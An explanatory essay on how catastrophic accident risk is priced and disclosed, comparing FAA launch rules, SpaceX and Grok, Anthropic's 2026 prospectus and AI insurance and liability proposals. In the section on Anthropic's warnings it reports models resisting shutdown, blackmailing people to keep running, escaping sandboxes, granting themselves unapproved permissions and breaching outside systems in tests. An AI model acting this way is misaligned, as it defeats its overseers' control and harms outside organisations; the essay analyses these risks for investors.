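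SpaceX listed in June and raised $75 billion, a record at the time. Its investors face accident risk from both its rockets and its AI model, Grok. Under a federal scheme, a regulator estimates how likely a launch is to cause harm and how much that harm could cost, but no such scheme covers Grok.

### How the launch regulator puts a price on an accident

A rocket that fails in flight can drop debris on bystanders. In January 2025 a Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, broke up during a test and scattered debris over the Turks and Caicos Islands, where a piece damaged a car. A worse failure could kill people on a ship or in a town.

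The FAA, which certifies aircraft, also licenses launches. For each launch, it calculates a maximum probable loss, which is the largest loss that has at least a stated probability of happening. That probability is 1 in 10 million for harm to the public and 1 in 100,000 for damage to government property, such as a launch pad. The launch company must buy insurance up to the maximum probable loss or show that it could pay that much itself.

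Suppose, with invented numbers, that a launch could harm the public in four ways:

| Accident | Chance per launch | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Debris damages a parked car | 1 in 1,000 | $50,000 |
| Debris sinks a fishing boat | 1 in 200,000 | $20 million |
| Debris hits an occupied building | 1 in 4 million | $150 million |
| Debris hits a crowded ferry | 1 in 50 million | $900 million |

The maximum probable loss is $150 million. The ferry accident would cost $900 million, but its probability is below the threshold, so the company does not have to insure against it, although the FAA does not assume the accident is impossible. With a probability of 1 in 50 million per launch, the accident has an expected cost of only $18 per launch, and the law leaves that part of the risk to others.

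The FAA's actual calculation uses the rocket's path, the ways it might break up and the number of people underneath, and then converts deaths and injuries into money. That conversion can be wrong even if the physics is right. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FAA was still using its 1988 value of $3 million per casualty. Doubling that value would nearly double the estimated loss from any accident in which most of the harm is to people.

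Congress set up the rest of the scheme in 1988. It capped the insurance that the FAA can require at $500 million for claims by the public and $100 million for government property. If claims by the public exceed the insurance, the federal government may pay up to another $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or roughly $4 billion today. It pays only if Congress provides the money and the launch company did not cause the accident through wilful misconduct. In the ferry accident, insurers would pay $150 million and the government could pay the other $750 million.

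| | Rocket launch | Large nuclear reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for the required insurance | Estimated loss at a 1-in-10-million threshold, up to $500 million | The most that insurers will sell, now $500 million |
| Who pays next | Federal government, if Congress agrees | Owners of all large reactors |
| Size of that layer | Roughly $4 billion | About $15.8 billion |
| Harm above both layers | Whoever is legally liable | Congress decides |

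The last row matters most to shareholders because a launch company's liability, unlike Constellation's, has no cap. SpaceX is protected up to a total of at most about $4.5 billion, and it could owe the public whatever a court awards above that.

Even so, an investor can learn more from a maximum probable loss than from the nuclear limit, because it depends on how bad an accident could be. It also comes with a probability. At 150 launches a year, close to SpaceX's recent pace, the chance that at least one launch does more harm than the FAA calculated is no more than about

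150 ÷ 10,000,000 = 1 in 67,000 a year,

provided that the FAA's estimates are right. An accountant would call such an event remote and leave it out of the accounts. The launch regulator starts from the same low probability and asks how much money the accident would take.

### SpaceX's own losses, and harm from Grok

SpaceX usually carries no insurance on its own rockets and satellites. The law does not require any, and launch participants must waive most claims against one another for damage to their own property, much as drilling companies do under knock-for-knock contracts. SpaceX's choice resembles BP's decision to go without insurance, but it is easier to defend because SpaceX has thousands of satellites, and losing a few dozen hardly affects the rest. The business carried on after a solar storm in February 2022 destroyed as many as 40 of the 49 satellites from a single launch.

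The value of the hardware also limits the direct loss. The indirect loss could be larger, since a failure can stop later launches, as the 737 MAX crashes stopped Boeing's deliveries. In July 2024 a fault grounded SpaceX's main rocket, the Falcon 9, for about two weeks. To estimate the cost of a long grounding, an investor needs to know SpaceX's monthly launch revenue and how many of its own satellites are awaiting launch, more than an insurance limit.

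Investors have neither a regulator's estimate nor the price of hardware to help them judge the losses Grok could cause. SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. In the weeks before, regulators in several countries had opened investigations into Grok because people had used it to make sexualised images of real women and children. That harm required neither an explosion nor a malfunction in the ordinary sense, and it was spread over a very large number of victims. Nobody has to calculate the largest loss Grok could cause at any given probability, SpaceX does not have to buy insurance up to such an amount, and there is no federal cover for losses above it.

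SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) recasts the company's past accounts to include xAI and the social network X, because Elon Musk had controlled all three. The group's reported past costs therefore include those of the AI business. To judge whether a large claim over Grok could be paid from rocket earnings, readers would also need to know which subsidiary runs Grok and whether the parent company has guaranteed that subsidiary's debts.

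SpaceX did publish uncertain numbers about other matters. It named 41 outside reports as sources of industry and market data, set out the assumptions behind its estimates of future markets, and warned that the estimates could prove wrong. A company could present an estimate of accident losses in the same way, but it would have less incentive to, because a large loss estimate would deter investors rather than attract them. Both kinds of estimate would be open to lawsuits, because the statutory safe harbour for forecasts does not cover a company's initial public offering.

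### Anthropic goes public

Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It added third-quarter results in early November and filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November. The SEC declared the registration effective the next day, and Anthropic set the price at $83 a share, with trading due to begin on 19 November (Anthropic, 2026). By the time the offering closed on 20 November, the underwriters had used their option to buy more shares, which brought the total to 1.127 billion shares, or about $93.5 billion at the offering price (Anthropic, 2026).

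Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, a court judges a registration statement as it stood when it took effect. A shareholder who claimed that Anthropic had hidden a danger would therefore have to rely on the 18 November wording. Most press coverage quoted the 26 October version.

In the October version of Anthropic's prospectus, the risk factors took up 93 of 335 pages (28 percent). SpaceX's took up 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus, four and a half times as many as in Meta's. Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, had 50,400, so a risk section can be very long without discussing human extinction. Much of Anthropic's list covers ordinary matters such as chip supplies,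 key staff and regulation.

Anthropic's cover page describes an unusual structure. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Its seven founders hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the board. SpaceX is also a controlled company, with Musk in control. Public shareholders in either company can sell in response to a warning, but they can't outvote the people who decide how much risk to take.

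### What Anthropic warns its models could do

Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. An existential risk is one that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. The nuclear, chemical, oil and aircraft companies had no reason to disclose such a risk, because even their worst accidents would be regional.

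The more specific warnings concern models that act on their own. Anthropic said that models could resist shutdown, or blackmail people to keep themselves running. It also said that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, may follow their instructions literally while defeating the user's purpose. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that Anthropic conceded a developer "cannot fully control any given output or behavior".

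Some of this had already happened. Anthropic disclosed that models had got round network restrictions and sandboxes (sealed test environments), and had given themselves permissions nobody had granted. Vedomosti's *Anthropic идет на биржу* (2026) reported that the listed risks included models that had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic had announced in July that its models had breached three real organisations in misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency, so investors could already have known. By including past events, Anthropic avoided the mistake that had led to lawsuits against Alphabet and Facebook.

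These incidents are the closest thing in the S-1 to the near misses that chemical and aircraft companies rarely describe to investors. The statement that models had been seen escaping would be true whether it happened in one test in ten or one in ten million. To judge how worrying the incidents are, a reader would want to know how many tests the company ran, how often a model escaped, what stopped it and whether the same fault could recur in a product that customers use.

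Anthropic also warned that people could misuse its models. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* lists weapons, fraud, violence and cyberattacks among the examples. Anthropic supported the cyberattack warning with a case from September 2025, when it detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to try to break into about 30 targets around the world. A few attempts succeeded. Anthropic also warned that its safeguards could become outdated, be bypassed by attackers or be accidentally switched off. Its checks on customers' identities vary with how the customer gets access.

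The last two admissions are unusually useful. Transocean had warned that accidents might happen but said little about how its own precautions might fail. An investor who reads that identity checks vary between sales channels can ask which channel has the weakest checks and how much of the company's revenue comes through it.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes a reference to designing biological weapons, which is probably the closest counterpart to a reactor meltdown in the severity of a single event. But Anthropic's role in such an attack would differ from Constellation's in an accident, because the attacker would need materials, skill and luck as well as a model, and a court would have to decide how much of the harm the developer had caused. A loss estimate would therefore depend on an untested point of law as well as the number of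 victims.

Anthropic also described a danger in its own business plan. Its models increasingly help to build their successors, which could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with less and less human involvement. Anthropic warned that flaws in one model could carry over to later ones, where they would be hard to find and fix, and that new models might arrive faster than its staff could test them. On one critic's reading, Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not pursue recursive self-improvement, which would mean that the company intends to increase this risk. A driller has no comparable reason to want more blowouts, although it does have a reason to take on more risk by drilling in deeper water.

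Before each release, Anthropic's managers must decide, under commercial pressure, whether they have tested the model enough. The company told investors that it could not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate or that it would identify every capability it should restrict, as IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* also notes. This disclosure is honest, but investors would learn more if Anthropic disclosed the standard its managers apply, such as the test result that would make them delay a release.

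Finally, Anthropic warned that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation for all of them. The record in other industries supports the warning. Competitors' losses after Bhopal and Deepwater Horizon were mostly temporary, but after Fukushima, Japan kept undamaged reactors shut for years. Fukushima is the more worrying precedent because AI developers could also lose permission to operate over an accident somewhere else.

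As quoted, none of these warnings about future harm includes a probability or a dollar amount. A reader can tell that Anthropic considers a very wide range of harms possible, but not whether its managers put the chance of a catastrophe within ten years at 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000. As in the hazardous plant example, that difference would affect a valuation more than almost anything else in the document.

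### The warning that insurers may not have enough money

Anthropic said that its insurance might not cover all liabilities from misuse of its models, the models' own behaviour or their use in high-risk settings. It also said that any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", as quoted by the National Law Review, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the exposure from a catastrophic AI incident. It added that the AI insurance market was young and that the company might be unable to buy some kinds of cover at a reasonable price.

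Anthropic warns about the insurance market as a whole, whereas Boeing warned only about its own policies. A reader of Anthropic's warning therefore cannot assume that a more careful company would have bought a larger policy.

It is still hard to tell how large an incident Anthropic had in mind, because the quoted sentence fits both a $2 billion incident and a $500 billion one. Insurers will sell a nuclear site at most $500 million of cover. They have paid more than $100 billion worldwide for natural disasters in most recent years, but they spread those losses over millions of separate policies. A $2 billion incident could exceed what insurers would offer one AI developer on a single liability policy, and a $500 billion incident could endanger the insurers themselves.

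Disclosing a policy limit and a retention would let shareholders estimate how much of an accident's cost insurance would cover. For example, if a company has $300 million of cover and must pay the first $50 million itself, insurers would pay at most $300 million of a $2 billion claim, and the company would bear at least $1.7 billion. Semafor reported that insurers were already short of capacity for AI companies before the offering, and that Anthropic would pay part of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors from its own funds.

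Contracts could shift some of the losses to customers, but customers want to shift losses to their AI suppliers. Bloomberg Law's article advises companies that use AI to require indemnities and insurance in their contracts with those suppliers. If a large customer has enough bargaining power, Anthropic could end up bearing more of the risk. A contract between the two also wouldn't bind a hospital whose computers an AI-assisted attack had disabled. The hospital could sue both, just as fishermen could sue Transocean regardless of what BP had promised. Congress requires launch companies and their customers to waive claims against one another, but AI companies have to negotiate each such waiver.

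### What Anthropic could pay

If insurance ran out, victims would depend on Anthropic's own money. On 30 June 2026 it had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments. Shareholders who sold in the offering kept the proceeds from their own shares, but Anthropic sold about 1.103 billion new ones. Ignoring fees, the separate private placement and whatever it has spent since June, it would have about

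$131.7 billion + 1.103 billion × $83 ≈ $223 billion.

That is more than three times what Deepwater Horizon eventually cost BP. Anthropic could survive a disaster costing eight times what would have ruined Transocean. Anthropic's market value is a worse guide to what victims could collect. CBS News reported that the market was expected to value the company at more than $1 trillion, but most of that reflects hopes of future sales, which a catastrophe could destroy in a day. Constellation, by contrast, would still own working power stations after an accident at one of its reactors.

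By 30 September, Anthropic had also committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That is four times the estimated $223 billion. The payments fall due over many years and Anthropic expects to meet them from revenue, but it owes many of them whether or not it uses the computers. If an accident bankrupted the company, its suppliers could claim compensation for the broken contracts and would compete with the victims for the same assets. The suppliers' claims would probably come to much less than the full commitment, because they would have to subtract what they earned by renting the computers to someone else. The claims could still greatly reduce the victims' share.

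A regulator could also order Anthropic to withdraw its models after an incident, as aviation regulators grounded the MAX. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter was $16.96 billion, or about $5.7 billion a month. At that rate, losing six months of revenue would cost $34 billion, nearly twice what Boeing expected the MAX grounding to cost. Anthropic would still owe payments under its agreements with SpaceX's AI business. It expects these to be about $3.1 billion a month once all the promised computers are running, or $18.6 billion over six months.

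SpaceX's shareholders therefore have a stake in Anthropic's safety. The agreements are worth up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX, and an accident involving Claude could endanger that income even if Grok played no part in it.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic recorded $72.4 billion of losses on convertible notes and similar instruments, mostly because the company had become more valuable. Accounting rules required it to report these losses even though they took no cash out of the business. The same rules would bar it from recording a provision for a catastrophe that has not happened.

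### Were the warnings frank or understated?

Journalists were mostly struck by how openly Anthropic discussed risk. Mills called the list "the wildest IPO risk factors in history", and the New York Times' *A Human Reads the Anthropic I.P.O. Filing* (2026) described the prospectus as "unparalleled in its willingness to discuss existential risk". That seems fair as a comparison with other companies. Anthropic warned of a disaster that has never occurred and that many people consider impossible, while Boeing's risk factors for 2017 did not mention crashes, although aircraft had crashed throughout its history.

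Critics compared the prospectus with what Anthropic believes. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* concluded that the company had played down the danger to sound like a normal business. He objected that the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it treated making models behave as intended as a routine problem. The objection to the passive voice is substantive. Anthropic wrote that AI could threaten humanity if systems were "misused, replicated, weaponized, or allowed to operate" with great autonomy, but did not say who would allow this. In many cases it would be Anthropic, which decides how much freedom its models have inside the company and what tools it offers customers.

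His comparison is the right one for judging candour, since a warning is frank if it matches what managers think. But it is much harder to check than a comparison with Boeing, because shareholders can read Boeing's 10-K but have no direct access to what Anthropic's founders think. Public statements provide some evidence. Boston 25 News reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that within six to twelve months AI could be able to lead a swarm of agents that took over the entire internet. Investors can ask whether the risk factors convey the same urgency. If a chief executive gives a date in a speech and the prospectus gives none, someone who reads only the prospectus is less well informed than someone who heard the speech.

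Anthropic's lawyers had the usual reasons to favour general wording in a prospectus. But strict liability under Section 11 also gave the company a reason to mention extinction, because a sentence about existential risk carries almost no legal risk and could defeat a claim that the company had failed to disclose it. Jay Ritter, a finance professor whom CBS News consulted, noted that companies going public routinely list a wide range of risks. Anthropic may have included existential risk because its managers fear it, because its lawyers wanted full protection, or both, and the text would look the same in each case.

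The reaction of investors suggests that the warning did not frighten many of them. Bloomberg Law's article cites reports that they tried to buy six times as many shares as were on offer. Perhaps they thought a catastrophe very unlikely. But their demand is also consistent with a fairly high estimate, because a shareholder who pays $83 can lose only $83. Suppose an investor believes that the share will be worth $120 if all goes well and nothing after a catastrophe. Ignoring the time value of money, the investor should buy as long as the chance of catastrophe is below

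1 − 83 ÷ 120 ≈ 31 percent.

The example shows only that strong demand for the shares is weak evidence of how safe buyers think the technology is for everyone else. Its 31 percent risk is not an estimate of the risk implied by the actual price.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that Anthropic had written at length about what could go wrong for shareholders but said little about the risks to the rest of the public, and he proposed a second prospectus for AI. His complaint is really about securities law. Anthropic's warnings tend to end with harm to its business because Item 105 requires companies to disclose what makes their shares risky. A company could comply by stating how many people might die and then explaining how those deaths would reduce its revenue.

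Large investors have some reason to want the broader information. Imagine an index fund with 2 percent of its money in Anthropic and 98 percent in other companies. An AI-assisted cyberattack wipes out Anthropic and reduces the value of everything else by 5 percent. The fund loses 2 percent from Anthropic and

0.98 × 5 = 4.9 percent

from the rest, so more than two-thirds of its loss comes from harm to other companies. But the fund could not avoid that harm by refusing to buy Anthropic's shares. The information would help it to decide how to vote or what rules to support, although the founders' special share means that its votes would rarely count for much.

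As a Delaware public benefit corporation, Anthropic must give shareholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its stated purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct. The law does not require the statement to cover accident scenarios or losses, and it lets the board choose the standards for measuring progress. Still, directors could use the statement to describe harm to outsiders without having to translate it into an effect on the share price.

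David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to pay for a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety. He called this a governance problem, and his point applies to the control of both companies. Disclosure lets investors price a risk or refuse it, but it helps people who own no shares only if the company changes what it does. Founders with a majority of the votes can publish an alarming warning and carry on, as long as enough investors still want to buy shares.

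It is also uncertain whether the warnings will continue. Anthropic ticked the box for a non-accelerated filer on the cover of its S-1, which is usual for a newly registered company. If the SEC adopts its May 2026 proposal, Anthropic could keep that status for at least five years and leave risk factors out of its annual reports. Under the rules in force in November 2026, it would have to include them in its first 10-K, early in 2027.

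### The large technology companies and OpenAI

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta also develop frontier models, but they have huge other businesses. They began to warn about AI years before Anthropic went public, in much milder terms. Alphabet wrote in its 10-K for 2018 that AI products could raise "ethical, technological, legal, and other challenges", and Microsoft warned the same year that algorithms might be flawed and data biased. Meta's 10-K for 2024 warned of harms including misinformation, discrimination and copyright infringement. These harms build up over many uses of a product, so they call for a different kind of warning than a single event that could cost more than the company is worth does.

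A large company has a legal reason to say less about the same technology, because if AI provides a tenth of its profit, the failure of one model may not be material to the whole group. This reasoning works for ordinary setbacks but not for a catastrophe, because the harm a model can do does not depend on its share of the company's revenue. Dow, for example, could not treat a toxic leak as minor just because it came from one of its smallest plants.

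Google, Amazon and Microsoft are also exposed to Anthropic's accidents. Anthropic has committed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. This $252 billion of future business depends partly on Claude's safety. Google and Amazon also own shares in Anthropic, so they could lose both a customer and an investment in an accident.

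OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so the public cannot yet read its risk factors. A company may submit a draft S-1 to the SEC confidentially and need not publish it until fifteen days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Deutschlandfunk's *Anthropic überflügelt bei Börsengang SpaceX-Erlös* (2026) reported that OpenAI had postponed its listing until 2027, partly because of growing doubts about the safety of AI models.

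For several years OpenAI told private investors on its website that it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it was hard to know what role money would play after human-level AI arrived. That warning was vaguer than Anthropic's about what might go wrong, but blunter about the financial result. Item 105 does not apply to private fundraising, although the ban on fraud does. Large private investors can ask for insurance policies and test results before they invest, while buyers of listed shares will have to rely on what OpenAI chooses to put in its prospectus.

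## Whether insurance and liability disclosures could carry over to AI developers

Insurance policies and contracts are easier to summarise for shareholders than safety tests, because they already specify dollar amounts and who has to pay. Constellation discloses its policy limits and the most it could owe the nuclear industry pool. Transocean explained who would pay for each kind of loss on a rig, and BP told shareholders that it mostly did without insurance. A condition in each company's industry made its disclosure possible, and AI developers meet some of those conditions better than others.

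### Limits, retentions and exclusions

Constellation can state its liability limit in one sentence because it is clear which policy would pay. Ordinary American policies exclude nuclear accidents, a single pool of insurers sells nuclear coverage, and the NRC sets the amount. Without that certainty, a reader would know the size of a policy but not whether it covered a particular accident.

AI developers meet half of this condition. Brokers quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report, say developers have the usual corporate policies, such as general liability and cyber insurance. Each policy has a limit and a retention, so a developer could publish the totals today. But most policies neither expressly cover nor exclude losses caused by AI. Insurers call this silent cover, and the broker Aon says that more than 90 percent of insured AI risks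 are covered this way.

Insurers are now preparing to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* explains that one form, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. A narrower form keeps the cover for physical harm, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. The insurer WR Berkley drafted its own exclusion, which would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

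A review cited by Bloomberg Law found that 2,369 generative AI exclusions had been filed for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the think tank CSIS, says more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites a report that state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests.

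These numbers overstate how far insurers have withdrawn cover. Insurers file separately in each state, so 2,369 exclusions come to about 48 per state, and filing an exclusion allows an insurer to use it but doesn't require it to. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had no plans to use its exclusion. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, warned leading insurers in October 2026 that it would advise clients to seek cover elsewhere if an insurer imposed an exclusion. A developer may not learn until its next renewal whether it will keep its current cover.

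Policies written specifically for AI still have low limits. CSIS puts the highest at $25 million to $50 million per customer, and Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models. Some policies cover a model only if the customer has listed it in advance and uses it as stated, according to Bloomberg Law. Others exclude any system whose workings the customer can't explain. Those would be nearly useless to a frontier developer, since nobody can yet fully explain how its models produce their outputs.

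Insurers have long judged new risks by a list of nine criteria. CSIS concludes that generative AI clearly fails three of them, because insurers do not know how large a loss could be, how often losses will occur or what their customers are doing with the technology. Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. They are much more worried about a fault in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once. An insurer that sold $50 million policies to 1,000 users of the same model could owe

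1,000 × $50 million = $50 billion

because of one fault.

The best-known figure for a developer's insurance cover is also uncertain. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds to cover multi-billion dollar AI* repeated the figure, but Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) noted that the newspaper had found disagreement about the amount, with $300 million as the upper end. Even $300 million was only 0.5 percent of the roughly $60 billion that OpenAI had raised from investors. A listed developer could settle such a dispute by publishing the amount of its cover.

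However, disclosing an insurance limit without its exclusions could badly mislead investors. Suppose an AI-assisted attack disables a hospital's computers and patients die. Cyber policies usually exclude bodily injury, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*, which relays a CNBC report. A general liability policy with the CG 40 47 exclusion would not pay for the deaths either if they arose from generative AI. A developer with $500 million of each kind of cover could truthfully report $1 billion of insurance and collect nothing for the deaths.

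A developer would therefore need to say how much of its insurance cover expressly includes harm from AI, how much excludes it and how much does not mention it. Its lawyers may dislike disclosing the last amount, because an insurer could quote any admission of doubt about coverage when refusing a claim. The developer can avoid this by saying only that a policy does not mention AI, which the insurer already knows.

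Companies should disclose directors' liability insurance separately from their other cover. Insurers paid the whole settlement of the first Delaware suit against Boeing's directors. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested that an insurer could sometimes refuse such cover because of a safety issue that a company had reported internally. If he is right, the policy might not pay in the cases where shareholders have the strongest evidence against the directors.

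### A maximum assessment needs a law

Constellation can disclose a maximum payment to the industry pool of about $3.5 billion because the Price-Anderson Act sets the payment for each reactor. No law sets such a payment for AI developers, so any maximum they disclosed would have no legal basis. For now, a developer can say only that it belongs to no compulsory pool and that no general limit applies to what it might owe the public. Its shareholders would be in roughly the same position as TEPCO's were before Fukushima.

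Cristian Trout, who now works for an AI insurance start-up, has proposed borrowing from the nuclear scheme. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, a 2024 workshop paper, he argued that developers should be liable for AI catastrophes up to a limit, whether or not they were at fault, and should have to carry insurance. Victims would claim only against the developer, which would avoid years of argument over which company in the supply chain was to blame.

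Compulsory insurance could also make developers less careful because insurers would pay for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this problem. Much depends on whether the company could have paid for its accidents without insurance.

Take an invented developer with $2 billion of assets and a model that could cause a $10 billion accident. A safeguard costing $10 million a year would reduce the annual chance of that accident from 0.4 percent to 0.1 percent. On average it would prevent

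0.003 × $10 billion = $30 million

of harm a year, so it is well worth buying. But the developer can lose only its own $2 billion, so the safeguard saves it just $6 million a year and it does not buy it.

Now suppose the law requires the developer to carry $3 billion of insurance. If the insurer can tell that the safeguard works, it can afford to reduce the premium by 0.003 × $3 billion, or $9 million. The developer then saves $15 million a year and buys the safeguard. If the insurer can't tell, it won't reduce the premium, and the developer again saves only $6 million.

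The same policy could do harm if the accident were smaller. The insurer would pay for all of a $3 billion accident, so the developer would have no financial reason to prevent it unless its premium depended on its precautions. Trout sees much less to gain from insuring small risks, partly because market pressure already makes companies careful about them. He recommends requiring only a few major developers to carry insurance, and only for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. He would also bar them from using pure captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent companies.

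The main objection is that insurers cannot price the risk. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that insurers can test an AI system far more cheaply than a reactor. He argues that even a crude premium, based on a company's size and how widely it deploys its models, would discourage reckless growth. That is true, but it would not persuade the developer in the example to buy the safeguard.

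Trout also reports that nuclear insurers in the 1970s estimated that a serious incident would occur about once in 400 reactor-years, while the estimate in a government report was once in 20,000. For 100 reactors, those rates mean one incident every four years and one every 200 years, respectively. According to Trout, only the insurers' estimate was correct to within an order of magnitude. This is encouraging evidence about insurers' judgment, although the comparison depends heavily on what counts as a serious incident.

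He wants frontier developers to form a mutual insurer, which they would own together and pay according to their risk and activity. If they refused, the government could require them to buy catastrophe cover and make insurers provide it through a joint company. Nuclear operators already use both arrangements. They own NEIL, which insures their plants, and buy liability cover from American Nuclear Insurers.

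Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that liability insurers would price AI cover in ways that encourage safety. Experience with cyber insurance partly supports them. After a breach, insurers have sometimes provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, because the findings might prove negligence. Withholding the findings lowers the insurer's bill but makes another breach more likely. Trout accepts this danger but replies that no-fault liability would remove the motive, since victims would no longer have to prove negligence. Even then, if a model had helped somebody make a weapon, the insurer could save money by hiding evidence of how much the model had contributed.

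Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would rely more on the courts. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposed strict liability and punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. A developer would then pay for a dangerous system while it still had money. But a jury would have to put a price on a disaster that never happened. Suppose an accident did $10 million of harm and had a 1 percent chance of doing $50 billion. The expected harm was about $500 million, but the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, or $100 million here. Investors would not know the maximum a developer could owe under Weil's proposal either, since awards would vary from case to case.

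CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop, modelled on Price-Anderson, for AI losses too large and too closely linked for private insurers to cover, and phase it in. The attacks of 11 September 2001 are a precedent. Insurers lost $32.5 billion and withdrew from terrorism cover, and builders and airlines could not get the insurance they needed until the government stepped in. CSIS argues that designing the support before an AI disaster would be better than designing it afterwards.

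Critics of Price-Anderson object that public money spares companies part of the cost of their worst accidents. The same objection applies to a backstop for AI developers, and it is stronger because some of them are already among the world's most valuable companies. CSIS also proposes that governments license independent organisations to verify developers' safety claims. A backstop that covered only verified developers would give them a reason to submit to checks, though taxpayers would still pay after a large enough accident.

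If Congress did create a pool, the disclosure could be very short. If five developers each had to contribute up to $8 billion after any member's accident, each could tell its shareholders that it might owe that much because of a competitor's model. Congress would also have to define what counts as one accident. Under Price-Anderson, three damaged reactors at one site could count as three incidents, and one fault in an AI model could harm 10,000 customers at once. Without a definition, shareholders could not tell whether that fault was one accident or 10,000, or how many times each developer might owe up to $8 billion.

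### Who indemnifies whom

Transocean could explain its indemnities in a few paragraphs because drilling contracts follow a common pattern. The indemnities were valuable because the customer was often an oil company large enough to pay for a spill.

AI developers share the first advantage, since they offer most business customers standard terms. ConductAtlas, a website that monitors companies' terms, quotes a clause that requires Anthropic's customers to defend the company against third parties' claims over what the customers or their users put into the service, and to pay any judgment. ConductAtlas also reports that Anthropic, in return, protects customers against intellectual property claims over its models' outputs, including claims about the data it used to train them.

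Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's prospectus disclosed some uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without an upper limit. Transocean's promises to cover part of the operator's losses were usually capped at $5 million or less. If 10,000 of a developer's customers each faced a $200,000 claim over the same training data, an uncapped indemnity could cost the developer $2 billion. Accounting rules on guarantees generally require a company to state the most it could have to pay, or to say that there is no limit. Shareholders would learn more if the company also said which kinds of claim the indemnity covers and whether it has any insurance for them.

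Indemnities from customers are worth much less to an AI developer than BP's was to Transocean. Most customers could not pay for a catastrophe, and their own insurers may have excluded AI. A single fault could also lead a developer to claim on thousands of indemnities at once, while many of those customers faced claims of their own. A developer that mentions these indemnities in its risk factors should therefore say that they offer little protection against its largest losses.

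Contracts can also limit what a developer owes its customers, but not what it owes people outside the contract. CSIS says that such limits leave the remaining risk with the businesses that use AI and, in the end, with consumers. A developer could show all of this in a table like Transocean's, with separate rows for copyright claims, a customer's lost business and attacks carried out through a customer's account. The row for attacks matters most for catastrophic accident risk, and the developer should not leave it out just because its contracts are unclear about it.

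### Losses that the company bears itself

BP could describe its lack of insurance so briefly because it knew what it had left uninsured and was large enough to pay for most accidents. The biggest AI developers meet both conditions about as well as BP did. Google and Microsoft already insure themselves through captive insurers, according to Trout, and the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits.

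AI developers go without cover for a different reason than BP, which thought insurance was poor value. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the largest AI companies would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". His company would benefit from a larger market, but the low limits on existing policies support his claim. Shareholders should know whether managers chose to go without insurance or could not find any, because if they could not find any, insurers have declined to take on a risk of that size.

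A developer could also overstate its insurance by counting coverage from a captive, an insurer it owns. Suppose it reports $1 billion of insurance, of which $700 million comes from its captive. Unless the captive has passed the risk on to other insurers, only $300 million would come from outside the group after an accident. The other $700 million would be the group's own money, which readers may already have counted as part of its cash.

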